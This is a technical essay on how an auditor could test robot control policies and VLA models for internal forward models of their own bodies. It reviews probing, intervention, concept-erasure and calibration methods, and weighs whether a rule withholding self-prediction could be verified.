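Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson reasoned that a robot's body is the one thing common to everything it does, so the part of a controller that stays the same when the task changes may represent the body. Using reinforcement learning, they trained a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob (hop up and down). They repeated this cycle 50 times and carried over only the policy's weights at each switch. For comparison, they trained other policies on a single behaviour each for the same number of training phases.

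The policy has two hidden layers of 150 neurons each. The researchers ran the trained networks on a shared set of robot states and linked any two neurons i and j whose activations over those states, hᵢ and hⱼ, satisfied

|cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)| ≥ 0.70.

Neurons joined by a chain of links formed a group. The researchers called the largest group in each layer the "self" and all the other neurons together the "task" group. Then they matched each neuron with a counterpart in the network after the next switch and gave the pair a persistence score. The score averages the similarity between the two neurons' activations and the similarity between their relationships to the rest of the layer.

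Over 916 switches in ten training runs, the "self" group scored 16.9 percentage points higher on average than the task group. The "self" group levelled off at about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second, while the task group had about 60 and 80. In policies that only ever walked, the largest group stayed very small, and in the first layer it scored almost the same as the other neurons.

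Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also altered the two groups while the robot learned a new behaviour. In 594 matched pairs of runs, they froze the incoming weights of equal numbers of neurons in one group or the other. Robots with a frozen "self" group did better than those with the other group frozen, by a median of 1.6 per cent. In another 504 pairs, they scrambled up to 40 neurons per layer. Scrambling the "self" group did more damage, but the median difference was only 0.6 per cent. The predicted direction held in 92.7 per cent of resamples of the pairs for freezing and 91.3 per cent for scrambling, and a rank-based comparison gave stronger support.

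The persistence gap also appeared in a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints and in a robot arm that learned sequences of tasks such as hammering and closing a tap. So it is unlikely to be specific to one body or to walking.

### What else could persist

The three behaviours shared the same flat floor, gravity and friction as well as the same body. Neurons that respond to a foot touching the ground would be useful for walking, wiggling and bobbing, and could persist for that reason. A better experiment would change one factor at a time. If the group represents the body, it should persist when gravity changes and reorganise when the legs get longer. If it represents falling and contact, the results should be reversed.

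The procedure also finds a "self" in every network, because it defines the "self" as the largest group and every network has one. The persistence score may favour large groups, because a neuron with 79 similar neighbours has more good candidates for a match than a neuron with unusual activity. Such a bias can't explain why training on several behaviours produced a large group and training on walking alone did not, but it could inflate the 16.9-point gap. A comparison with equally large groups chosen by some other rule would show by how much.

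The freezing result adds little to the persistence score, since freezing neurons that normally change little during learning should have little effect. The scrambling result is more informative because it suggests that the group matters slightly to performance.

The group might represent the body perfectly without predicting anything. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the left front knee is bent would be useful in every task, but it represents only the present state. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did not test whether the group forecasts the result of a command. An earlier robot from the same laboratory shows what such a test could look for. According to Columbia Engineering, the robot moved around for about three hours while a network learned how its motor actions relate to the space its body fills. Anyone can give that network an action and check its output against the robot, but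 the persistent neurons have no comparable output.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues claim only "continuity through change in the same physical agent", and they disclaim self-reflective awareness as well as consciousness.

### Controllers trained on many bodies and objects

When a robot's body or the objects it handles vary during training, a policy with memory can perform better by inferring which body and objects it is working with. In an early example, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) trained a recurrent policy in simulation, constantly varying the physics, and then moved it to a real hand. No training objective required the policy to identify the physics.

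Small probes then predicted from the policy's memory whether a quantity was above or below its average. Their accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial, but for the cube's size it passed 80 per cent within seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy in the Rubik's cube policy was only 50 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less for turning a face. Among policies trained to turn a plain block, accuracy for the block's size rose with the amount of variation in training, from 68 per cent with the least to 83 per cent with the most.

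The other two quantities they probed were gravity and the length of the simulator's time step, so none of the four was a property of the hand. The evidence about the hand comes from a different experiment, in which the team disabled a random joint after the tenth successful flip of the cube. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted with no change to its weights. Wiping the policy's memory caused a similar setback in speed, which suggests that the policy was using what it had stored. But a policy could adjust to a broken joint by abandoning grips that fail, without representing the joint or predicting its movement. A useful next step would be to train a probe to identify the failed joint. It would need to beat a probe given only the current sensor readings, because those may already make a motionless joint obvious.

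A small drone policy provides more direct evidence about a robot's own body. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent policy with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. A linear probe predicted the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from this policy's memory with an R² of 0.949, although no loss term trained the policy to estimate that ratio.

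This ratio determines what a command will do. Let T be the ratio and c the commanded thrust as a fraction of the maximum. A level drone then accelerates upwards at

g(Tc − 1),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With c at 0.5, a drone with T = 2 hovers and one with T = 3 accelerates upwards at half of g. A policy that has T could therefore predict the result of any thrust command. It could also use T only to choose a command, since hovering requires c = 1/T. That is an inverse model, and it is all that imitation rewards.

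The hovering formula also gives the probe a shortcut, because the policy receives its previous command as an input, and in a steady hover T can be calculated from that command. The memory might therefore hold little more than a running average of recent commands. An auditor could check this by training a second probe on the recent commands and velocities, without the activations.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one locomotion policy on a huge variety of randomly generated robots, without telling it which body it had. When they ran it on four kinds of humanoid, the average activations in its second layer were similar across bodies during the first second, but formed a separate cluster for each body by the fifth second. The policy also kept walking when they locked a knee, added weight or attached stilts. They interpret the clusters as internal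 models specific to each body. However, different bodies soon move differently and produce different sensor readings, which could separate the clusters even if the network predicted nothing.

Other recent controllers contain more information about the body because their designers built it in. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026), the robots earn reward for moving in ways that help a second network estimate their dimensions and mass. That network estimates total mass to within about 0.25 kilograms for robots weighing up to 100 kilograms. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a dedicated module that identifies the change in a walking robot's body within half a second of someone placing a 5-kilogram load on it. Anyone writing a withholding rule about components would have to decide whether to allow modules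 like these, since they estimate the body without predicting its movements.

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to training for self-prediction. Its humanoid walks without cameras, and during training an extra network had to predict the body's velocity, sensor readings and surrounding terrain at the next time step. The researchers removed this network after training. In the last layer before the policy's output, linear probes still recovered the true velocity with an R² of 0.76 and the extra network's velocity estimate with an R² of 0.88. The extra network received the policy's internal state but no separate command, so it learned a closed-loop forecast. When the researchers fed its forecasts back into the policy for one second, the imagined robot moved plausibly when it was already climbing stairs but lost its balance just after its foot first struck a step.

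An auditor also has to check that a decoded property belongs to the robot. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a policy's internal estimate reflects the centre of mass of a bar that the robot picks up or pushes. The forearm's centre of mass would also affect the movement, and a probe trained while only the bar varies can't show whether the network represents the two separately.

### Changing the weight of a limb

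Suppose the mug-reaching arm normally moves 10 centimetres when given a command of 10. An auditor straps a weight to its forearm, and the same command now moves it 6 centimetres. After a few movements, a body-specific forward model should predict 3 centimetres for a command of 5, even if the arm has never tried that command with the weight on. The auditor can look for this prediction with the probes and controls described earlier for action-conditional prediction.

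Watching the arm is not enough to show self-prediction, because a policy might just learn to send larger commands. It would now have to command about 17 centimetres to move 10, and an inverse model could produce that number without predicting anything.

The auditor should also put the same weight in the mug. Predictions about the arm should then change while it holds the mug and return to normal when it lets go. With the weight on the forearm, the predictions should stay changed whatever the gripper is holding. A policy that represents only a general increase in load would not show this difference.

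*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a suitable positive control, a forward model for four-legged robots. The model's memory reflects both which body the robot has and how fast that body is moving. The model receives a description of the body at every step, so the auditor could change the description and check that the test detects the change.

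### Delaying the sensors

A delay forces a policy to act before it has seen the results of its latest commands. Volkinshtein and Meir (2009), in *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, proved that a controller which performs a rich enough set of tasks correctly under a delay D must have enough information to work out the present state:

x(t) = F(memory, x(t − D)).

Their simplest example is a point that the controller has to push to a target as fast as possible. Suppose the controller can't tell whether the point is at 0.2 or at 0.6. If the target is at 0.4, it must push right in the first case and left in the second, so it will push the wrong way in one of them. But if the only possible targets are the two ends of the range, it can always push towards the target without knowing where the point is. The need for a forward model therefore depends on the tasks, as it does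 in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

Volkinshtein and Meir's definition is also weaker than it sounds. A list of recent commands would count as the memory, because the present state follows from the old state and those commands. The theorem doesn't require any part of the controller to calculate the present state.

An auditor can use the mug-reaching arm to test whether a policy does something equivalent to this calculation. The arm moves half the remaining distance each time, and the mug is at 20 centimetres. Suppose the latest image shows the gripper at 0, but the policy has since sent commands of 10 and 5. The gripper is now at 15, so the next command should be 2.5. A policy that ignored the delay would send 10 and overshoot the mug. If the policy receives its recent commands as inputs, the auditor can change the recorded 5 to 7 and leave the image unchanged. A policy that compensates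 for its own movements should then send 1.5.

This test is fair only for a policy trained with delays. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced an unwanted up-and-down oscillation in their drones by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suggest that the policy relies on changes in velocity to infer what its earlier commands did. The oscillation fits that explanation, but a controller that only reacts to its sensors can also oscillate when its readings arrive late.

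### Replaying the same motion

In a replay test, the auditor gives the policy the same sensed motion twice, once caused by its own command and once by something else. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2021) describes a robot that made the same 24 movement patterns in two contexts. In one it moved an object itself, and in the other the object's motion had an outside cause. A recurrent network trained to predict its inputs came to damp its sensory responses when the robot was the cause and amplify them when it wasn't. An auditor could use this network as a positive control before testing a policy trained only to act.

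Playing back a recording alone won't work on many policies. If a policy involves no randomness and receives only sensor readings, an identical recording produces identical activations and commands, whether or not the commands reach the motors. The auditor has to change the policy's record of its own command, either in its inputs or in its memory, while keeping the images the same. This allows four combinations of recorded command and images, with movement coded as 1 and no movement as 0.

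| Movement expected from the command | Movement in the image | Signed error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe could compute the signed error itself by subtracting one movement from the other. The size of the error (the last column) is better evidence because no weighted sum of the two movements can produce it, but the auditor still needs to make the comparison with a randomly weighted copy. The auditor should then change the signal and see whether the robot responds as if something had pushed it.

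Robots built with explicit prediction-error signals show what a working signal does. In *Distributed Recurrent Neural Forward Models with Synaptic Adaptation* (2015), each leg of a six-legged robot has its own forward model, which predicts foot contact from a copy of the motor signal. When the predicted and actual contacts keep differing, the leg searches for a foothold or lifts higher. The robot in *Robot self/other distinction* (2020) treats a low prediction error during its own movements as evidence that it is observing itself.

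A robot can also cope with self-caused sensations without predicting them. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes simulated robots whose light sensors also pick up interference from their own motors. These robots coped without predicting the interference and subtracting it, which is how their success would usually be explained. A robot might, for example, slow its motors whenever it needs a clear reading. Good performance despite self-caused interference is therefore weak evidence of self-prediction.

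### Policies without memory

If a policy chooses each command from the current observation alone, a = π(o), and keeps nothing between steps, an inspector can tell without any probes that it can't compare its predictions with later observations. The policy might predict the next observation while choosing a command, but that prediction is lost when the step ends, and its activations at the next step depend only on the new observation.

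A policy without memory will have the same activations for a given image whether the arm moved or someone pushed the mug. It therefore can't use a forward model to distinguish changes it caused from outside changes, which is one of the two uses of such a model that Butlin and colleagues associate with embodiment. OpenVLA has no image history, so it fits this description as long as its software clears all stored activations before each new image.

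The argument doesn't exclude other kinds of self-prediction. Within a single step, a policy without memory can still forecast the results of possible commands and choose one of those commands. Bush and colleagues' ResNet for Sokoban had no memory, yet its plans could be decoded with probes.

Memory can also be easy to overlook. Pan and colleagues' humanoid and Eschmann and colleagues' drone both receive their previous command as an input, which they can compare to some extent with the result by using a velocity reading. The Columbia quadruped's network has no memory of its own, so an inspector would need to check whether its 48 input numbers include the last command. LocoFormer has no recurrent loop of the usual kind, but it stores activations from earlier steps, and a six-layer version could draw on about 18 seconds of them. A robot that keeps learning while it works can also carry information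 forward in its weights.

The comparison may take place outside the policy as well. In many legged robots, including Pan and colleagues' humanoid, the policy sends a target angle q\* for each joint, and a simple controller turns it into a torque. A common form is

torque = k₁(q\* − q) − k₂q̇,

where q is the joint's actual angle, q̇ its speed, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. If the target is 30 degrees and the joint is at 20, the controller responds to the difference of 10. The target is normally where the joint should go. But a policy could learn to send the angle it expects the joint to reach, and the controller would then be comparing a prediction with feedback, although the policy itself remembers nothing. The formula is the same in both cases, so the inspector would have to examine how the policy chooses its targets.

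Some drones also have a Kalman filter, which predicts the drone's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The inspector would need to check whether the filter's predictions use motor commands or only motion sensor readings.

Finally, the robot's body can serve as memory. If the wrist stays slightly turned after every large command, the next image contains a trace of that command, and a policy that stores nothing between steps could still use it.

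## What an audit that finds nothing establishes

If an auditor runs all of these tests on a robot policy and finds no forward model, either the policy has none or the tests missed it. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often the tests miss a forward model that exists and how often they falsely detect one.

### The wrong layer

A probe may be able to read a quantity from some layers of a network but not from others. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied large video encoders, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting features of hidden parts of a video. They generated videos of a ball moving at a known speed in a known direction and trained linear probes on every layer. The probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction only from about a third of the way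 through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy on this second task jumped from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent, peaked in the middle third of the network and declined towards the output.

An auditor who probed only the early layers would have concluded that the network encodes the ball's speed but not its direction. Auditors cannot rely on the one-third mark either. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), probes for physical plausibility were almost as accurate in the first layer of a video model (69.8 per cent) as in the best one (70.1 per cent).

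Testing every layer is the obvious remedy, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers. If each layer's test had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 60 per cent.

### The wrong variable, or too easy a test

The auditor also has to choose what to look for. Joseph and colleagues' networks stored motion direction and physical plausibility in almost unrelated sets of activations, although both became readable at the same depth. A probe for one would therefore have been a poor substitute for a probe for the other. Similarly, probes for the Sokoban agent's next few moves found little, while probes for each square found its plans.

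A test can miss an ability that its task doesn't require. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the components that compare nearby patches over short times, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14. The network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent, because a still image contains no motion. Likewise, a policy that predicts collisions only when something is in the way might show no sign of doing so in an empty workspace.

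Information can also be spread so widely that a small intervention has no effect. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read the direction of motion from the activations, removed what the probe had used, and repeated this with new probes until none could read the direction, which took 40 to 50 rounds. Changing the activations along a single probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target on average, compared with 90 for random guessing. Changing them along all the probes' directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree.

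A probe may read a quantity well but give the wrong direction for changing behaviour. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that navigate a grid or shop on a simulated website. In 34 to 58 per cent of the grid positions tested, depending on the model, a linear probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the choice. It worked more reliably to push them along a direction learned from how activations normally change when the values of actions change. A failed intervention with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information.

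### Tests that change the network

Some tests retrain the network before examining it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes adapting a network to new tasks and checking whether what it learns fits a particular model of the world. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that this retraining can destroy the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

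Researchers repeated an experiment on a network trained to predict orbits and tried to recover the gravitational force from it. In unfamiliar solar systems, a linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force when it used the unchanged network, compared with 0.45 when it used the raw inputs. After the researchers retrained the whole network to output the force, the correlation was only 0.05. The retraining data contained only one value for the star's mass, and the network's representations of speed and distance had deteriorated.

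The same method also produced the opposite error, making a network appear to hold information it had not learned. None of the networks had learned to predict a simulated supernova well, and the linear probe's estimates of the supernova's energy were off by about 140 per cent on average. Retraining reduced this error to 18 per cent by teaching the network the answer.

Internò and colleagues conclude that auditors should leave the network unchanged and use simple probes. Retraining can still show how readily a network applies what it has learned to a new task. But a withholding rule concerns the robot in its current state, so an inspector should examine the weights that will run on it.

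### Decoders that do the predicting

A powerful probe can learn to make predictions itself, and so seem to find a forward model in a network that has none. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure part of this risk. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

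| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally good at the real task, but the large neural network does nearly as well when there is nothing in ELMo to find. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but were more selective on the second.

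For a robot, the equivalent of a word might be a time step in the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to sequences by giving all states at the same position the same random label, and an auditor could do the same for all states at the same time step.

A control task of this kind measures memorisation, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal probe for it would only memorise. A probe that is bad at memorising can still compute its answer, for example by adding a gripper's position to its commanded step. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. This penalises complicated probes, but a probe that adds a position and a step is simple.

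An experiment on a VLA illustrates the problem. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) saved 404 states from a simulated task with two mugs and ran 32 chunks of commands from each. They then trained a probe that used OpenVLA-OFT's activations and a chunk to predict how far the mugs would move. The probe multiplied features of the activations by features of the chunk, so it could predict different effects for the same chunk in different states. Its R² on new episodes was 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for a probe in which a chunk had the same effect in every state. They conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects.

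This experiment varies the command while holding the state fixed, but OpenVLA-OFT doesn't take a command as input. Only the probe combined the state with a candidate chunk, and it could have learned how from thousands of simulated outcomes, so the forward model may be in the probe. Attributing the forward model to the network would require the control probe described earlier, which gets the exact state from the simulator instead of the activations.

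### Any network, any algorithm

Interventions might seem to solve this problem, since they test how the network itself behaves. Many rely on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable inside the network affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable in the algorithm affects the algorithm's output.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first learn a reversible map φ that rearranges the activations h into separate variables. They replace one variable with its value from a different input and convert back:

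h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one variable replaced).

They then count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, some map makes any network match any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed;
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input;
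- every layer can lead to every output;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

A robot that recalls reaches from a memorised list could therefore pass for one that uses a forward model to choose its reaches, provided it issued the same commands.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues found maps that did work on held-out examples, in a task where a language model has to name which of two people received something from the other. With flexible maps, models with random weights matched the chosen algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions on those examples, although they couldn't do the task.

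An auditor who restricts the map or probe, for example by allowing only linear probes, could miss a forward model that is stored nonlinearly. In the first layers of Internò and colleagues' orbit network, a small neural network recovered the force better than a linear probe did. Allowing any map or probe, however, could lead the auditor to find a forward model everywhere. Sutter and colleagues attribute this difficulty partly to the lack of an accepted theory of how networks encode information. Citing Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they note that without such a theory there is no principled way to choose a probe.

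One of their results suggests a partial solution. As a 410-million-parameter model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough, and a linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. An auditor could therefore make the decoder more powerful step by step and compare the trained policy with a copy that has random weights. A forward model is more credible if a simple decoder finds it only in the trained policy than if a powerful decoder finds it in both.

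### Calibration on networks with a known forward model

An auditor can also choose a test by trying it on positive controls and on otherwise identical networks that engineers haven't trained to predict.

Suitable robot models already exist. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes VLAs trained with the extra loss

L = 1 − cos(MLP(x), z),

where x stands for the activations for the image, z for features of the future scene, and MLP for a small network that tries to predict z from x. As with FutureNav, the robot runs without this small network, so an inspector couldn't identify such a VLA from a list of parts.

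Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two such copies of Fast-WAM in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*. One learned to predict future video as well as actions, and the other learned only actions. A linear probe predicted future visual features better from the first copy. The difference was small in the early layers and grew with depth. An auditor could use this pair to choose which layers to test for closed-loop forecasts. The pair is less useful for estimating false alarms, because both copies build on a video generator that had already learned to predict.

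Setting a threshold requires testing networks without predictive training. In *The Right Future for Action* (2026), linear probes used three encoders' current features to predict how those features would change. The R² was 0.152 for V-JEPA 2, which learned by prediction, 0.126 for DINOv2, which didn't, and 0.404 for VGGT, which was trained to recover three-dimensional geometry. Each probe predicted a different encoder's features, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But any fixed threshold low enough to detect V-JEPA 2 would also have flagged VGGT.

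Calibration also has to use the same test as the audit. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang trained linear probes on two networks built to simulate Atari games and recovered the positions of objects. Both networks are known to contain forward models, but a probe for present positions would also succeed on many networks that don't. An auditor looking for action-conditional prediction needs to know how often the audit's own test succeeds on networks that have it.

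### How much a negative result lowers the odds

Suppose the auditor tries a test on n planted models, meaning networks with a known forward model, and it finds them all. The test might still miss a fraction m of such models. The chance of finding all n would then be (1 − m)ⁿ, so the largest miss rate still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the test catches 10 out of 10 planted models, the upper limit is 26 per cent, and if it catches 60 out of 60, the limit is 5 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 planted models with no misses. If the test missed one of ten, the limit would be 39 per cent.

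These figures assume that the planted models are independent. Sixty copies of one VLA with slightly different training would count as far fewer than sixty independent models, because a test that worked on one would probably work on most of the others.

To interpret a negative result, an auditor needs the test's sensitivity (the share of forward models it finds), its specificity (the share of networks without one that it clears) and an estimate of how likely a forward model was before the test. If 70 of 100 robot policies contain a forward model, a test with 80 per cent sensitivity misses 14 of them. With 90 per cent specificity, it correctly clears 27 of the other 30. It therefore clears 41 policies, of which 14, or 34 per cent, contain a forward model.

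The table gives the same calculation for other values, with specificity fixed at 90 per cent.

| Chance of a forward model beforehand | Sensitivity | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 40% |
| 70% | 80% | 34% |
| 70% | 95% | 11% |
| 30% | 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% |

The sensitivities in the first and third rows are the lowest compatible with finding 10 out of 10 and 60 out of 60 planted models. To reduce the chance from 70 to 5 per cent, the auditor would need a sensitivity of about 98 per cent, and demonstrating that would take nearly 150 successes in a row.

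The starting figure of 70 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The real figure should be higher for a policy with memory that learned many long tasks by reinforcement learning than for one that imitates demonstrations from single images. Two auditors who agree about everything in a test could therefore still disagree about what its result means, because they started from different figures.

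Repeating the audit helps only if the second test could fail for different reasons than the first. In the 70 per cent example, a second negative result from an equally good and fully independent test would lower the chance from 34 to 10 per cent. If both tests use linear probes and the network stores its predictions in a nonlinear form, both will miss them, and the second result adds almost nothing.

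Specificity is harder to establish than sensitivity, because engineers can train a forward model into a network but can't guarantee that a network trained without prediction lacks one. The Sokoban agent would have seemed to lack one, so a test that correctly detected its plans would have seemed to give a false positive. A network with random weights is a safer negative control, but it doesn't behave like a working policy.

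### Why planted models may be easier to find

An audit's sensitivity to planted models probably overstates its sensitivity to models that emerge without anyone intending them. In the VLAs with the extra loss, training rewards activations from which a small network can predict the future, which is almost exactly what a probe needs. The auditor may also know which layer received the loss and which features that layer was trained to predict. Training a policy only to act does not reward making its predictions readable to a probe.

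Before testing OpenVLA-OFT, Jeong and colleagues tried their method on a simple vehicle, using a representation they had built from its equations of motion. The probe was correct to about 15 decimal places for all 671 candidate actions. This confirmed their mathematics, but it is weak evidence of how well the probe would work on a representation that nobody designed.

An emergent forward model might also cover only some movements, as Freeman and colleagues' module did. A planted model trained to predict whole scenes is less likely to have such gaps.

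Auditors can make the calibration more realistic by making it harder. One team could plant forward models at different depths, in different forms and for only some actions, then mix the altered policies with ordinary ones and give them to the auditors without revealing which are which. The set should also include networks in which prediction emerged and researchers later traced the mechanism, such as the Sokoban agents, though there are very few of these and none controls a robot arm. Even this test would overestimate the chance of finding a forward model that a developer had hidden on purpose.

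### Erasing a prediction

Concept erasure takes a different approach. Instead of asking whether a probe can read a quantity, the auditor removes the quantity from the activations and watches whether the robot's behaviour suffers. *LEACE* (2023) presents a widely used method with a mathematical guarantee. It changes activations h to

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The method therefore subtracts the part of the activations that has a linear relationship with the label, and it does so with the smallest possible change.

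Suppose the label is whether a glass is about to fall. After erasure, the average activation is the same for glasses that will fall and glasses that won't. *LEACE* proves that these averages are equal exactly when no linear predictor can do better on average than one that ignores the activations. The proof covers every loss that is convex in the prediction.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear codes. For example, two activations could each be either 1 or −1, and a glass could fall only when they are equal. If each activation averages 0 for both outcomes, *LEACE* would change nothing. But the product of the two activations is 1 when the glass will fall and −1 when it won't, and later layers of a network could easily compute that product.

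Some linear information can also survive if the auditor scores predictions in another way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. For example, suppose an activation is always 0 when the glass will stand. When the glass will fall, the activation is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but given one glass of each kind, choosing the one with the higher activation identifies the falling glass 75 per cent of the time.

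If performance drops after erasure, the policy may have been using the prediction, but erasure may also have removed other information it needed. Glasses mostly fall when the gripper is close to them, so erasing the prediction that a glass will fall would also erase some information about the gripper's position. If the arm then misses the mug, the loss of that position information may be the cause.

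The choice of erasure method also affects the result. *LEACE* tested how much language models rely on parts of speech by erasing that information at every layer. This raised LLaMA 7B's error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, apparently because it also damaged other useful information. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect, so both results passed the usual control, but an experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

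A policy may still have made a prediction even if it performs as well after the intervention as before. It might have stored the prediction in a nonlinear form, kept a second copy in another layer, or recomputed it from the image.

Wang and colleagues ran an erasure test on robot models that comes close to what an audit needs. They removed information about the future from the visual features that Fast-WAM reads when it chooses commands. This changed the commands less than drawing new random noise for flow matching did. They then built RelayWAM, which adds a pathway for carrying predictive information to the part that chooses commands. The same erasure, applied around layers 12 to 20, clearly changed RelayWAM's commands. RelayWAM is therefore a positive control for the use of predictive information, and it makes the negative result for Fast-WAM more credible.

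Fast-WAM still benefited from learning to predict. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera angle and other conditions, its success rate was 51.5 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for the copy trained only on actions. Learning to predict may have improved how the network represents the present scene, which would help it even if it never used a forecast.

The test is more seriously limited for self-prediction, because Wang and colleagues erased only the part of the future that the robot's current state and the demonstrated action didn't explain. They deliberately left in place much of what a forward model of the robot's own body would predict, such as where the arm will be after a command. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Fast-WAM uses predictions of its own movement.

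An auditor could test this more specifically by erasing the predicted result of a command while preserving the current positions of the arm and objects. If the policy had been using that prediction to avoid knocking over glasses, it should now knock over more of them but still pick up mugs just as well when no glass is in the way.

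## Whether a withholding rule could be verified

An inspector's work would depend heavily on what a withholding rule forbids. The rule could ban prediction losses in training, design features that make self-prediction more useful, networks that encode self-prediction whether or not they use it, or the use of self-prediction. An erasure test could help enforce a ban on use, but it would be irrelevant to a rule that banned only prediction losses.

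| What the rule forbids | What an inspector needs | What a pass means | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss for predicting the environment, at any stage of training | Complete training records and a way to check them | Nobody rewarded the network for such prediction | Prediction emerges anyway, or comes from another model |
| Self-prediction encoded in the network | The weights, a simulator, and networks with known forward models | The tests found no self-prediction | The tests missed it |
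| Self-prediction used in control or perception | All of the above, the rest of the robot's software, and permission to change activations while the robot works | Changing the tested predictions made no difference | The network has a second copy, or another component does the predicting |
| Memory between steps, or goals more than one step away | The design, the software and the list of accepted instructions | The robot lacks that ability | The network can still predict within a single step |

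The wordings that are easiest to check reveal the least about what the network computes, which is what the arguments about consciousness concern.

Suppose a company builds a warehouse robot that drives between shelves, picks up parcels and packs them into crates. Its policy is a VLA built on a backbone whose training data is undisclosed. The developers first trained the policy on demonstrations, with an extra loss for predicting the next camera view, and then used reinforcement learning in a learned simulator. They removed the view predictor before release. The policy can use the last five seconds of images, and the company updates its weights every week using recordings from robots at work.

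### Checking the training records

An honest developer can hand over the data, code and loss for every training stage it ran, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The inspector then searches the code for any loss that compares a prediction with a later observation. The warehouse robot fails at this step because one of its losses compares the predicted next camera view with the actual one.

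The rule would have to settle some borderline cases. Reinforcement learning often trains a network to estimate future reward, which depends on what the robot will do. A language model is also trained to predict, although it predicts text. If text prediction counted, the rule would exclude almost every VLA.

An inspector who doesn't trust the developer also has to check that the records are true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways to do this without repeating the whole training run. The inspector can retrain the network from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the weights come out nearly the same. This is expensive, so the inspector would do it for only a few segments. A cheaper check relies on the fact that a network fits examples slightly better just after training on them. For an example d and weights W, the memorisation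 score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

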